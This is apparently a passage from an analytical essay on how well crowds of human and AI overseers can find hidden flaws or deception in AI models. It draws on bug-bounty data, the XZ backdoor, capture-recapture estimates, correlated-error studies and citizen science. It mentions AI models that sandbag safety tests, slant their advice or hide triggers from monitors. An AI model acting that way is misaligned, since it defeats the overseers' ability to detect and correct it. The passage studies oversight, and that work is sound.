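The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and established hunters turned to Tier 0 systems and found more flaws there than before. The tier reflects the importance of the system, not the difficulty of the flaw, so this doesn't show that money helps people find harder flaws. It does show that a quiet period can be misleading. In June 2024, an observer would have seen one Tier 0 flaw every three months and might have concluded that those systems were nearly free of flaws. Unless a batch of new flaws happened to appear that summer, both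 the flaws and people able to find them were already there.

Money also limits how many people will search. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* models a bounty as a contest in which people of differing ability decide whether searching is worth the cost. In this model, even an unlimited crowd may not find the bug.

Suppose, for example, that a flaw carries a single prize of $10,000, that searching costs each person $500 in time and succeeds 10% of the time, and that everyone who finds the flaw has an equal chance of the prize. If *n* people search, each can expect to win $10,000 × (1 − 0.9^n)/n. This covers the cost when 16 people search but not when 17 do. With 16 searchers, the flaw is found 81% of the time. Inviting a million more people wouldn't change this, because none of them could expect to win enough to cover the cost of searching. Doubling the prize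 raises the number of searchers to 39 and the chance of finding the flaw to 98%.

Those figures hold only if everyone knows the flaw exists. If people think there is only an even chance that it exists, the $10,000 prize is enough to pay for just one searcher. A bounty for finding deception in an AI model would have this problem if people thought deception unlikely. Paying overseers a salary avoids the problem, but someone then has to decide that a search that will probably find nothing is worth a hundred salaries.

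### How often two hunters find the same flaw

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that a second person or team independently reported 340 of 2,679 serious flaws (12.7%), usually before the developer had published a fix.

| Software | Serious flaws | Reported more than once | Of those, reported three or more times | Expected if all flaws were equally easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
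| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% | about 20% | 6% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% | about 30% | 7% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% | about 30% | 12% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% | – | – |

The last column gives the share we would expect if, after the initial report, further reports arrived at random and at the same rate for every flaw in that software. Third reports are two and a half to four times as common as this would predict. Some flaws must be much easier to find than others, or have stayed unfixed much longer.

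The records list a single finder for 87% of these flaws. If that person had been looking elsewhere, the flaw would have stayed open longer, though we can't tell how much longer. So a crowd can find many flaws overall even when finding each one usually depends on a single person.

The true rediscovery rate is probably higher, because people have little reason to report a flaw again once a fix is public, and developers do not always record duplicates. The rate also varies with severity. Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, told Herr and colleagues that its hunters rediscovered 16.9% of flaws in the most severe class and 28.1% in the next.

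Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, found less overlap in a collection of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that a private group of researchers had kept secret. Outsiders discovered and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stock over a typical 90 days and 5.76% over a typical year. Over the full 14 years of data, the figure was 40%. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

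Skilled people had picked these flaws to break into systems, so the flaws are probably a better guide than the average browser bug to what a capable deceiver would rely on. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the overlap is low partly because private and public hunters look for different flaws and use different methods.

Overlap can also help us estimate how much nobody has found yet. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, borrows a method that biologists use to count the frogs in a pond. They catch n₁ frogs, mark them and let them go. A week later they catch n₂ frogs and count the number *m* that already have a mark. The pond then holds about

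N = n₁n₂/m

frogs. Now replace the two catches with two teams of bug hunters. If the teams find 40 and 60 flaws and have 6 in common, the software has about 400 flaws, and they have found 94 of them. If they have 30 in common, it has about 80, and only 10 remain.

Low overlap therefore suggests that many flaws remain unfound, and high overlap suggests that few do, as long as the teams work independently and all flaws are about equally easy to find. The second condition often fails. Suppose the software has 50 easy flaws, each of which either team finds 80% of the time, and 200 that neither team can find. Each team reports about 40 flaws, with about 32 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 50, when there are actually 250. Low overlap can also mislead, because two teams that specialise in different kinds of flaw will have few finds in common even when little is left.

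Ablon and Bogart suggest that the overlap in their data may be low because flaws are so plentiful that another nearly always exists, because flaws are very hard to find, or both. If flaws are that plentiful, fixing the ones a crowd finds achieves little. Geer points out that removing one flaw is an improvement when there are six but has no detectable value when there are six thousand.

Geer recommends having three or more independent teams test the same target. An AI developer could do this with its outside evaluators by keeping their findings separate until the end. The resulting estimate of how many problems remain would be a rough minimum, because hard-to-find problems lower it.

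### Flaws that survived years of public review

OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that as much as two-thirds of web traffic relied on in 2014. For about two years, its public code contained Heartbleed, a flaw that could let attackers obtain a website's private keys. Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon then found it within days of each other. Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* argues that if even OpenSSL could not attract enough reviewers, other code has little hope of doing so, and that companies should pay people to look for bugs.

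Raymond's defenders can fairly reply that Heartbleed did not test his claim, because millions of people used OpenSSL but very few read its code. However, if every old flaw is explained by too few reviewers, no flaw could ever count against the claim, and it becomes useless as a guide to how many reviewers are enough. Assessments of oversight should therefore count the people who have closely examined the relevant part of a system, since the number who were free to examine it is of little use.

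In 2026, AI models began finding much older flaws. *AI Pentesting Agents* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes another in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, the software that starts a machine before its operating system loads. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers had revised the faulty code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and automated testing projects had targeted it. Google's AI found the same flaw independently.

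Large batches of flaws turned up as well. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) is by the sole maintainer of radare2, a program with more than a million lines of code. The program had undergone years of automated testing, and earlier in 2026 it had received a round of fixes for flaws found by an OpenAI tool. The maintainer then received 372 more reports from Anthropic's scanner, each with instructions for reproducing the flaw, and none was a false alarm. According to pancake, Firefox 150 included 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found.

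A single person maintains radare2 as a hobby, so its 372 flaws are weak evidence about how well many reviewers catch bugs. Firefox is a better test. It has a professional security team and has paid outside researchers to find bugs for more than a decade, yet together they still missed hundreds of flaws.

A more expert crowd reviewed HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge. HAWK was a candidate for a United States standard, and it had survived two years of a public selection process that invites cryptographers to break the candidates. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

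Here one strong searcher, with some human help, took less than three days' work to find a weakness that a field of specialists had missed for two years. A system that can do this might also work out which hiding places specialists would overlook. The HAWK result doesn't prove this, because nobody had hidden the weakness, and finding a gap in a piece of mathematics is a different skill from predicting where people will look. The model's developer also chose to publish this success, and schemes that resisted the model would get less attention. Still, the result is a reason to put less weight on a long record of expert scrutiny, which people often treat as strong evidence of safety.

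### The XZ Utils backdoor

Heartbleed and the HAWK weakness were mistakes. The closest case to deliberate deception is the backdoor, or secret way in, planted in XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had sent in useful changes for more than two years and become one of the project's maintainers. In February 2024 this person released a version with malicious code hidden in what looked like test files. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public code repository, where a reviewer would normally look. On some systems the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on a server through its remote login program.

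Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later while he was measuring something else. He wrote to the oss-security mailing list on 29 March 2024 that login attempts were using a surprising amount of processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings, which anyone could check against the released files. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

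Optimists can fairly count this as a success for having many people in a position to notice a problem. The attacker prepared for years and fooled the project's other maintainer, but the backdoor added half a second of computing time, and one of the program's many users cared about the delay and knew how to trace it. One discovery was enough because Linux distributors removed the backdoored versions as soon as they heard about it.

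But code review, which Raymond had praised, did not catch the backdoor, and a more careful attacker might have avoided the delay that exposed it. Freund was an expert who happened to look in the right place, and he was not obviously weaker than the attacker. The case is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to deceive everybody than of what happens when the deceiver is much more capable than all of them.

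We also cannot tell from this case how often people catch such backdoors. If attackers plant *b* backdoors and people catch each one with probability *d*, we hear about *b* × *d* of them on average. One catch is the expected result of a single backdoor that was certain to be found, but also of a hundred backdoors with a 1% chance each, in which case about 99 would still be in place. We can't infer the catch rate from the short time to discovery either, because we would not yet know about a backdoor that takes twenty years to find.

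The only direct way to learn *d* is to plant backdoors, so that someone knows *b*, and count how many the searchers find. People can make backdoors very hard to see, as the Underhanded C Contest shows. Entrants in this programming competition write code that looks clear and innocent but does something subtly malicious. Geer cites the winning entries as examples of flaws that are practically impossible to find.

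### Human hunters and AI agents

By 2026, AI agents were finding flaws that earned bounties. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes SLYP, an agent that academic researchers built to search compiled commercial programs without their source code. It found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows, for which Microsoft paid $203,000, or about $5,200 per flaw.

There is good evidence that agents find different bugs from people, and this matters more for oversight than which of them finds more. *PROBE* (2026) compared the findings of AI coding agents with bugs that human maintainers had fixed. For each of 28 types of bug, it measured what share of the human-fixed bugs an agent found, and what share of the findings from another run of the same agent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the second share was 6.3 times the first for the median type of bug, and 2.9 times the first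 for the type on which the agent and humans agreed most. Agents therefore find different examples from people even within a single type of bug, so a preference for certain types can't fully explain the difference. The maintainers' fixes are an imperfect record of what people can find, though, since maintainers may notice some bugs and decide to leave them.

People still catch bugs that AI agents miss, so a human crowd can add something when working alongside them. This is one of the more encouraging results for human overseers. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), even eight agents together missed 23 of the vulnerabilities in the test.

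Different models seem to find many of the same flaws. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten models rediscovered 84 of 95 flaws that other AI systems had originally found, a far higher share than the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues report for serious flaws. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a benchmark gives every model the same software to search, while bug hunters choose their own targets and usually have only until the fix comes out to find a flaw.

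AI bug hunters have built their record largely on flaws that are easy to confirm. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they focused on memory corruption because such flaws were relatively easy to validate. A program that corrupts its memory will often crash under a checking tool, which confirms that the flaw is real. A model that quietly gives worse advice on some subjects, or holds back effort on a safety test, produces no such crash, so people and agents would have a harder time proving what they had found.

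## Correlated errors and shared blind spots

The crowd-size calculations so far assume that each searcher succeeds or fails independently. Real searchers have often read the same papers, learned the same methods and used the same tools, so if one overlooks a hiding place, most of the others may too. How much this weakens the crowd depends on whether an organiser pools the searchers' judgments or needs only one of them to succeed, and people often confuse the two.

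A simple model divides each searcher's performance on a case into a shared part and a personal part:

X = √ρ·W + √(1−ρ)·ε

W and ε are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All searchers share the same W on a given case, but W varies between cases. It might be high when the deception resembles a famous example and low when no searcher's training covered anything like it. Each searcher has a separate ε for personal skill and luck. The square roots keep the standard deviation of each searcher's performance at 1 and make the correlation between any two searchers' performances equal to ρ, the error correlation.

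### An average stops improving, but the best keeps rising

Suppose that the searchers each rate how suspicious a system looks, and that X is the error in one searcher's rating. If they pool their judgments by averaging *n* ratings, the personal errors shrink but the shared error stays, and the average has a variance of ρ + (1−ρ)/n. The average of *k* independent ratings has a variance of 1/k. Setting the two equal gives

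k = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ),

which is the number of independent searchers that *n* correlated ones are worth. As *n* grows, *k* approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. At ρ = 0.6, three searchers are worth 1.36 independent ones, ten are worth 1.56, and a million are worth 1.67. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, used this kind of comparison for expert advice and called the upper limits "remarkably low".

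It would be a mistake to conclude that a search for one hidden thing gains nothing after the second searcher. The best of many follows a different formula. W is the same for everyone, so the best performer is simply the person with the highest ε, and the best performance is

√ρ·W + √(1−ρ)·(highest ε).

W averages zero over many cases, so the expected best is √(1−ρ) times the expected best for independent searchers, and it keeps rising slowly as the crowd grows. For 10,000 searchers at ρ = 0.6, it is 0.63 × 3.85, or about 2.4 standard deviations above the average searcher. About 80 independent searchers would do as well on average. The correlated crowd would need more than a billion people to reach 3.85.

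The expected best still makes the correlated crowd look better than it is, because everyone in it shares W's bad luck.

| | 10,000 independent | 10,000 at ρ = 0.6 | 80 independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best (standard deviations) | 3.85 | 2.44 | 2.43 |
| Chance of clearing a bar at 2 | over 99.9% | 71% | 84% |
| Chance of clearing a bar at 3 | over 99.9% | 24% | 10% |
| Highest bar cleared 99% of the time | 3.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

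In the unluckiest 1% of cases, W lowers every searcher's performance by at least 1.8 standard deviations. The 10,000 correlated searchers can therefore achieve 99% success only if the bar is no higher than about 0.6, which a single searcher has a 27% chance of clearing. Fifteen independent searchers would be just as reliable at that bar. So if "reliably" means 99 times in 100, correlation of this size removes nearly all the benefit of having so many searchers, even though it reduces the expected best performance by only a little over a third.

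In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) derive the same division into shared and personal parts for any quorum. They also prove that if one vote is enough for approval, a growing committee will eventually approve everything, for any correlation below 1. Likewise, if one alarm is enough to flag a system, a large enough crowd in this model would flag every system, whether deceptive or honest.

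Both results depend on the normal curve, which gives every searcher some chance of success, however small, but in practice searchers may have no chance of finding what is hidden.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

People can make correlated errors without meeting. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed this for safety-critical software. Engineers had hoped to make such software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. If the teams' mistakes were independent, two programs would rarely fail on the same input.

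Eckhardt and Lee write θ(x) for the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers both fail on *x* with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent, the chance of failing together would be only the first term, the square of the average failure rate. The variance adds to this unless every input is equally hard, so even programmers who work in complete isolation will fail together more often than independence predicts.

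Suppose each searcher has an independent 10% chance of catching any given deception in one half of all deceptions, and no chance of catching any in the other half. Someone who knew only the average chance, 5%, would expect 100 searchers to catch a deception with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. They would actually catch almost everything in the first half and nothing in the second, or about 50% overall, and 10,000 searchers would also catch about 50%.

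This blind spot would be very hard to notice by comparing searchers two at a time. Any two searchers both miss 90.5% of the deceptions, and they would both miss 90.25% if their errors were independent. An analyst who fitted the model with W and ε to these pairs would estimate ρ at about 0.19 and predict that 100 searchers succeed 86% of the time and 10,000 searchers more than 99.9% of the time. Statistics on pairs therefore cannot show whether some deceptions are merely harder to find or impossible for these searchers to find. An organisation can learn more by giving the same planted deceptions to a large crowd and counting how many nobody finds.

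Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989), extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. If method A fails on a share θ_A(x) of attempts and method B on a share θ_B(x), the chance that one program of each kind fails on the same input is

E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. A group that uses both methods can then do better than independence predicts.

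Suppose the searchers in the example above all read transcripts. Suppose also that someone who examines the model's internal workings instead would have a 10% chance of catching each deception the readers cannot find, but no chance of catching the half they can. Fifty readers and fifty examiners would then catch any given deception with probability 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. This mixed group has the same size and average ability as 100 readers but catches nearly twice as many deceptions.

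Training can reduce this kind of variety. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. Similarly, training overseers on the same few known deceptions could make each of them better but leave them all with the same blind spots.

### Separate programmers, same mistakes

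*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic experiment on this question. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, with a different set for each program. They then ran every accepted program on the same million inputs and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

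Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), about 127 such inputs would be expected if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. All the shared faults in the researchers' preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Even the student with the most experience of this kind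 of software, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and mislead different people in the same way, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory implies. They also suggest that compilers and routine tests catch unusual mistakes but leave the ones many programmers make. If so, an AI developer that removes the deceptions its ordinary tests reveal could be left with a disproportionate share of deceptions that most people miss.

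The experiment covered a single problem, and most of the programmers were inexperienced. Supporters of the voting method criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused some of them of inaccurate statements in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Shape of Code reports that other researchers replicated the result, with varying rates of shared faults.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The agents used 23 models from several companies, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the initial tests. At least two of these programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures were independent.

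The researchers had the agents write in three programming languages, Pascal, Python and Rust, partly to see whether this would make their failures less alike. The choice of language seems to have made almost no difference. Shape of Code counted the shared failures within each language separately and got 426, 424 and 424. Since the total is only 429, two or more programs in every language must have failed on at least 416 of those inputs. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

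Even so, voting greatly reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Correlated errors make a group less reliable than it would be if its members failed independently, but the group can still be much more reliable than one member.

It is difficult to establish how much better a group of overseers does than a single one when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the level of reliability aircraft need. The same problem would apply to overseers. If twenty independent searchers each miss half of all deceptions, about one deception in a million will get past all twenty. To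 check that figure directly, someone would have to plant several million deceptions.

### AI judges and shared AI assistants

Li and Hai provide the most detailed recent measurements of error correlation, though their judges are language models rather than people. The 28 models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject items with known answers. The four tasks were to check a claim against evidence, spot an arithmetic error in a worked solution, find a bug in a short program, and tell a true answer from a popular misconception. In each task, missing the flaw is loosely comparable to missing a deception.

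Running the same model several times gave almost no independent information. The median correlation between reruns was 1.00 and the average 0.84, and a majority vote of three reruns was barely better than a single run. Between smaller, openly available models from different families, the correlation was about 0.58 on sound items and 0.60 on flawed ones. The middle 90% of measurements ranged from about 0.24 to 0.85.

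From this, Li and Hai calculate what would happen if the majority were infinitely large. If each judge is right with probability *p*, above one half, the majority is still wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A single judge who is right 80% of the time errs in 20% of cases. At ρ = 0.6, an infinite majority of such judges errs in 14%. Over the measured range of correlations, the figure runs from 4% to 18%. Actual panels improved modestly too. Going from 3 models to 25 reduced losses from errors by between 11% and 21% on three of the tasks and slightly increased them on the mathematics task.

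Li and Hai found no clear evidence that using models from different companies makes their errors less correlated. In the raw data, models from the same family were slightly less correlated on flawed items (0.48) than models from different families (0.60), but the difference was indistinguishable from noise once they adjusted for the task and the models' ability. The eight leading commercial models they tested seemed more alike than the smaller ones, with average correlations on flawed items of 0.78 for misconceptions (ten pairs of models) and 0.90 for fact-checking (three pairs). With so few pairs, this is weak evidence that more capable models share more blind spots.

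Asking for step-by-step reasoning may help somewhat. It lowered the estimated correlation among eleven of the smaller models on all four tasks, although the drop on mathematics could easily be due to chance. On fact-checking, the correlation between reruns of the same model fell from 1.00 to about 0.80.

The model also implies that unanimous approval by nine judges can be weaker evidence that an item is sound than approval by eight of the nine. This can happen when judges' errors are more alike on flawed items than on sound ones, because complete agreement is then typical of cases in which every judge has been fooled in the same way.

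All this matters for human overseers because many will use AI assistants, often the same one. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, warns that people who rely on the same few models take on the same blind spots. Sprague runs HackerOne, which profits from human bug hunters, but the mathematics supports the warning. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion about banks and other firms whose AI agents share an underlying model. In their theory, adding agents never removes the risk from the shared model, but they have not yet fitted the theory to real data.

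Suppose 100 people each have an independent 10% chance of finding a deception, and an assistant finds half of all deceptions. Anyone who hands the search over to the assistant becomes five times as likely to succeed. But if all 100 do so and the assistant gives everyone the same answer, the chance that at least one of them finds the deception falls from over 99.99% to 50%. If ten people keep searching by themselves, the chance is 83%. An organisation that judges its searchers individually would encourage them to switch to the assistant, because each person's record improves even as the group becomes more likely to miss a deception.

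The loss comes from replacing the human search, so an organisation could avoid it by having people search and record their findings before they consult the assistant. Li and Hai did not measure how closely people's errors follow their assistant's, which will depend on how much of the work people leave to the assistant.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Since overseers cannot assume independence, they need some way to judge how much remains hidden after a search. The method Geer borrowed from biologists, usually called capture–recapture, also gives a direct estimate of what two searchers have both missed. If they find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with *m* in common, then

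missed by both ≈ (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / m.

An independent second searcher should find the same proportion of the flaws the first searcher found as of those the first missed. Of the n₁ flaws the first found, the second found *m* and missed n₁ − m. Of the flaws the first missed, the second found n₂ − m, so the ratio of n₂ − m to the number both missed has to equal the ratio of *m* to n₁ − m.

*Fuzzers vs. AI*, by Groß (2026) of Google's Project Zero security research team, compares two tools that look for bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer, which generates huge numbers of test programs and watches for crashes. BigSleep is an AI system that reads newly written code and tries to demonstrate any bug it suspects. Between April and September 2026, Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities that led to a fix, and BigSleep found 45.

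The overlap in the bugs the two tools reported was 25%. Groß says this comparison tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that once developers fix a bug one tool has reported, the other can no longer find it. In separate experiments that tested whether each tool could have found vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was about 60%.

If the overlap means the share of all distinct vulnerabilities that both tools found, 25% corresponds to about 16 in common, and the formula gives about 38 that both tools missed. An overlap of 60% would mean about 31 in common and only 3 missed by both. If the overlap is instead a share of Fuzzilli's finds, the estimates of what both tools missed rise to about 112 and 16. The 60% also comes from a different set of bugs, so applying it to these six months is questionable. Estimates ranging from 3 to 112 are little help in deciding whether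 a search is complete.

Flaws that are hard to find make such estimates too low, and the size of the error depends on how closely the two searchers' chances rise and fall together. Write *p* and *q* for their chances of finding a given flaw, which differ from flaw to flaw. With *N* flaws in total, the estimated total will be about

N · (E[p]·E[q]) / (E[p]·E[q] + Cov(p, q)).

If the flaws that are easy for one searcher to find are also easy for the other, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. In the earlier example, where half of the deceptions are impossible for anyone to find, E[p]·E[q] and the covariance are both 0.0025, so the estimate is half of the true number.

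Geer recommends using three or more teams, which would reveal some of this dependence because the overlap between their lists would differ from pair to pair. But a deception that no team can find won't appear on any of the lists.

The comparison is more useful for deciding which overseers to add. Whichever overlap is right, a substantial share of the bugs in Groß's data could be found by only one of the tools, and Groß recommends using both. A second fuzzer of the same kind would probably have found fewer of the bugs that Fuzzilli missed.

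### Can diversity beat ability?

The best-known mathematical argument for variety comes from Hong and Page, in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). They imagine a problem with a finite number of possible solutions, one of which is best. Each solver has a fixed method that can start from any solution and improves on it until it gets stuck. A solver's ability is the average quality of the solutions where it gets stuck. In a group, members take turns, each starting from where the others have stopped, until nobody can improve the solution.

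Their theorem mainly assumes that no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point, that wherever a group might get stuck short of the best solution, some type of solver in the wider population can improve on it, and that one type has a higher average ability than all the others. Hong and Page prove that, if an organiser draws a large enough pool of solvers, a randomly chosen group of a certain size will outperform a group of the same size containing the pool's top performers.

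In the proof, a very large pool contains many copies of the single best type, so the top performers are all identical and get stuck in the same places. A large random group almost certainly contains every type, and by assumption at least one type can always make progress until the group reaches the best solution.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked this argument in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Thompson pointed out that the theorem fails unless different solutions have different values, a gap that is easy to repair. Thompson's more serious complaint was that the repaired theorem is trivial. The random group succeeds because the assumptions guarantee that somebody in it can always help, and the "best" group fails because it is effectively made up of copies of one solver. Thompson argued that calling this a proof that diversity beats ability gives a social claim unearned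 mathematical authority.

Thompson is right about what the theorem proves. The theorem assumes that some solver can always make progress. For oversight, this means assuming that the overseers have no shared blind spot, which is the question at issue. The model also lets each member build on the others' partial progress, but someone looking for a hidden trigger may get no sign of being close until they find it.

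Hong and Page also ran computer simulations in which the top performers were not copies of one another, and random groups still tended to outperform them. However, they assigned the values of the solutions at random, so a method that did well in one place had no reason to do well elsewhere. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), made the problems less random and found that groups of the best performers could then outperform random groups. Expertise is more useful when lessons from one case carry over to the next, as they do to some extent in most real investigations.

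Only the modest claim that copies of one good searcher add little still holds, and Li and Hai's reruns confirm it. An organisation should therefore value a recruit for finding deceptions that the existing crowd misses. In the earlier example, 100 searchers catch half of all deceptions, and another 100 of the same kind would leave the success rate at 50%. Suppose the organisation instead adds 100 people who each have a 2% chance of catching any deception that the crowd misses, but catch none of those it already finds. Their average score is 1%, a fifth of the existing searchers', but they raise the crowd's success rate to 93%.

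## Picking the best or pooling everyone: citizen science and forecasting tournaments

A crowd can use its best answer only if someone can tell which answer is best. Engineers can usually confirm a reported software flaw by reproducing it, but if someone suspects that a model's advice is subtly slanted, there may be nothing to reproduce. The organiser must then either combine everyone's judgments or rely on people who have been right before.

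Suppose 100 people each estimate some quantity, and their errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 units. The table shows how far off the answer is on average, first with independent errors and then with mildly correlated ones.

| Answer used | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One person's, picked at random | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Average of all 100 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
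| The closest of the 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Even when a shared error skews the average, somebody's estimate is usually close to the truth. But without a way to check, nobody can tell which of the 100 estimates is the closest.

Citizen science, in which members of the public help with research, has used both picking the best contributors and pooling everyone's answers. Forecasting tournaments show how well pooling and track records work when the answer isn't known for months.

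### Pooled votes in Galaxy Zoo

Most large galaxies are either spirals, which have arms, or smoother ellipticals. By 2007 astronomers had far more pictures of galaxies than they could sort by eye, so the Galaxy Zoo website asked the public to help. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008) describe in *Galaxy Zoo* how they turned the answers into a catalogue. Anyone who sorted at least 12 of 15 practice galaxies correctly could join. About 100,000 people made some 40 million classifications of 893,212 galaxies, which gave roughly 38 useful votes per galaxy.

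Most of these galaxies had no answer key, so the team pooled the votes. Everyone started with equal weight. The team then gave more weight to people who tended to agree with the majority, recalculated the results, and repeated this until the weights settled. A galaxy entered the "clean" catalogue if at least 80% of the weighted votes agreed on its type. Lintott and colleagues warn that this method favours majority opinion and that people can agree on a wrong answer.

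The volunteers agreed with professionals more than 90% of the time in most comparisons. On the direction in which spirals turn, they matched an astronomer's catalogue in 99.6% of cases, and the astronomer had made the mistake in all ten disagreements. But most of the comparisons used only the galaxies that reached the 80% threshold, which were about 36% of the total. *Radio Galaxy Zoo* (2015) compared volunteers with experts on 100 images chosen largely because they were difficult to classify, and the volunteers' most popular answer matched the experts' in 74 cases.

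Some errors were common to the whole crowd. An expert team examined 12,534 of the galaxies that volunteers called elliptical and rejected 1,676. This was partly because the experts wanted a very pure sample, but also because the website's instructions never mentioned discs, which astronomers take as a sign that a galaxy is not a true elliptical. A hundred times as many volunteers reading the same instructions would probably have made the same mistake.

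The clean catalogue also contained 18,946 anticlockwise spirals and only 17,571 clockwise ones. The team showed people mirror images of the galaxies and found that the volunteers were biased towards answering "anticlockwise", which the votes alone could not have revealed. Someone organising overseers could likewise show them the same case in altered forms to see whether their verdicts follow the evidence.

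The successor project, *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013), asked amateurs for finer details, such as how tightly a galaxy's spiral arms wind. It collected more than 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies, and at least 90% agreed with those of professional astronomers. Pooling amateurs' answers therefore works well when most people can see the relevant feature and they mostly make different mistakes.

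### Planets that the software missed

NASA's Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of more than 150,000 stars. A star looks slightly dimmer when a planet passes in front of it, and software searched the records for dips that repeat at regular intervals. On the Planet Hunters website, volunteers looked for the dips by eye.

In *Planet Hunters*, Schwamb, Lintott and colleagues (2012) tested the volunteers by adding the dips in brightness that imaginary planets would cause to 6,494 real records and mixing these in with the others. Usually ten people looked at each record. Together they detected at least 85% of planets that were four or more times as wide as Earth and orbited in less than 15 days. The rate fell rapidly for smaller planets. A Jupiter-sized planet dims a Sun-like star by about 1%, but an Earth-sized one dims it by 0.0084%, which is very hard to see on a graph.

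Volunteers still caught planets that the software had overlooked. *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (2014) counts more than fifty such candidates, including PH1b, the first known planet in a system of four stars. For the project's first two finds, however, the software had detected the dips, but the candidates then failed a later stage of checks, according to Schwamb and colleagues.

Better software and more data recovered many of the volunteers' finds. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler, III* (2012) reports that two of them showed up readily in a later run covering eight quarters of observations. The software then improved further, and *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VII* (2015) compared its results with 63 published candidates from Planet Hunters. It accepted 38 as planet candidates, detected four more but rejected them as false alarms, found a different signal around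 eight of the stars, and found nothing around the other 13.

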